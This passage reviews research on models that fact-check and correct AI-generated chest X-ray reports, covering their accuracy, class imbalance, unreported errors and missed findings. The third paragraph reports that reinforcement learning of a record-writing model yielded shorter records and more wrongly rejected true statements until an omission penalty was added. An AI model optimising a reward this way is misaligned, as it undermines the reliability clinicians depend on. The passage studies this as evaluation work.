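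Other checkers take the X-ray itself as input. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on X-rays paired with true findings and with false ones that they made by reversing, moving or replacing the true ones. The model distinguished true findings from false ones with an accuracy of 90% to 94% on four datasets. But false findings far outnumbered true ones, so on the dataset where the model reached 94%, calling every finding false would have been right about 91% of the time if the test set had the same mix of true and false findings as the whole dataset. The researchers left omissions to future work.

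In a follow-up, *Automatic Correction of Generative AI Reports using Fact-Checking Model-guided LLMs*, Mahmood, Yan and Syeda-Mahmood had a language model rewrite the sentences that the checker rejected. Across seven report generators, four automatic metrics rose by an average of 13.5% to 48.2%. RadGraph F1 for MAIRA-2, for example, rose from 0.58 to 0.63. The system can turn "no pneumothorax" into "pneumothorax", but it can't add a finding that the draft never mentions. The study doesn't report how many correct sentences the rewriting made wrong.

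Checkers can also reject true statements when their evidence is incomplete. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) studies a system in which one model writes a record of up to 12 findings and a judge uses it to strike out statements in a report. If the record doesn't mention effusion, the judge may strike out a correct "no effusion". The researchers trained the record-writing model three times with rewards for better checking. The run with the shortest records, which covered an average of 7.62 findings, had the largest rise in wrongly rejected statements (21.1%), and the run that covered 11.87 had the smallest (4.2%). A penalty for omissions made every record cover all 12. Pneumothorax and fracture were still almost never flagged after training, so such a checker would be unlikely to detect that a draft had missed either.
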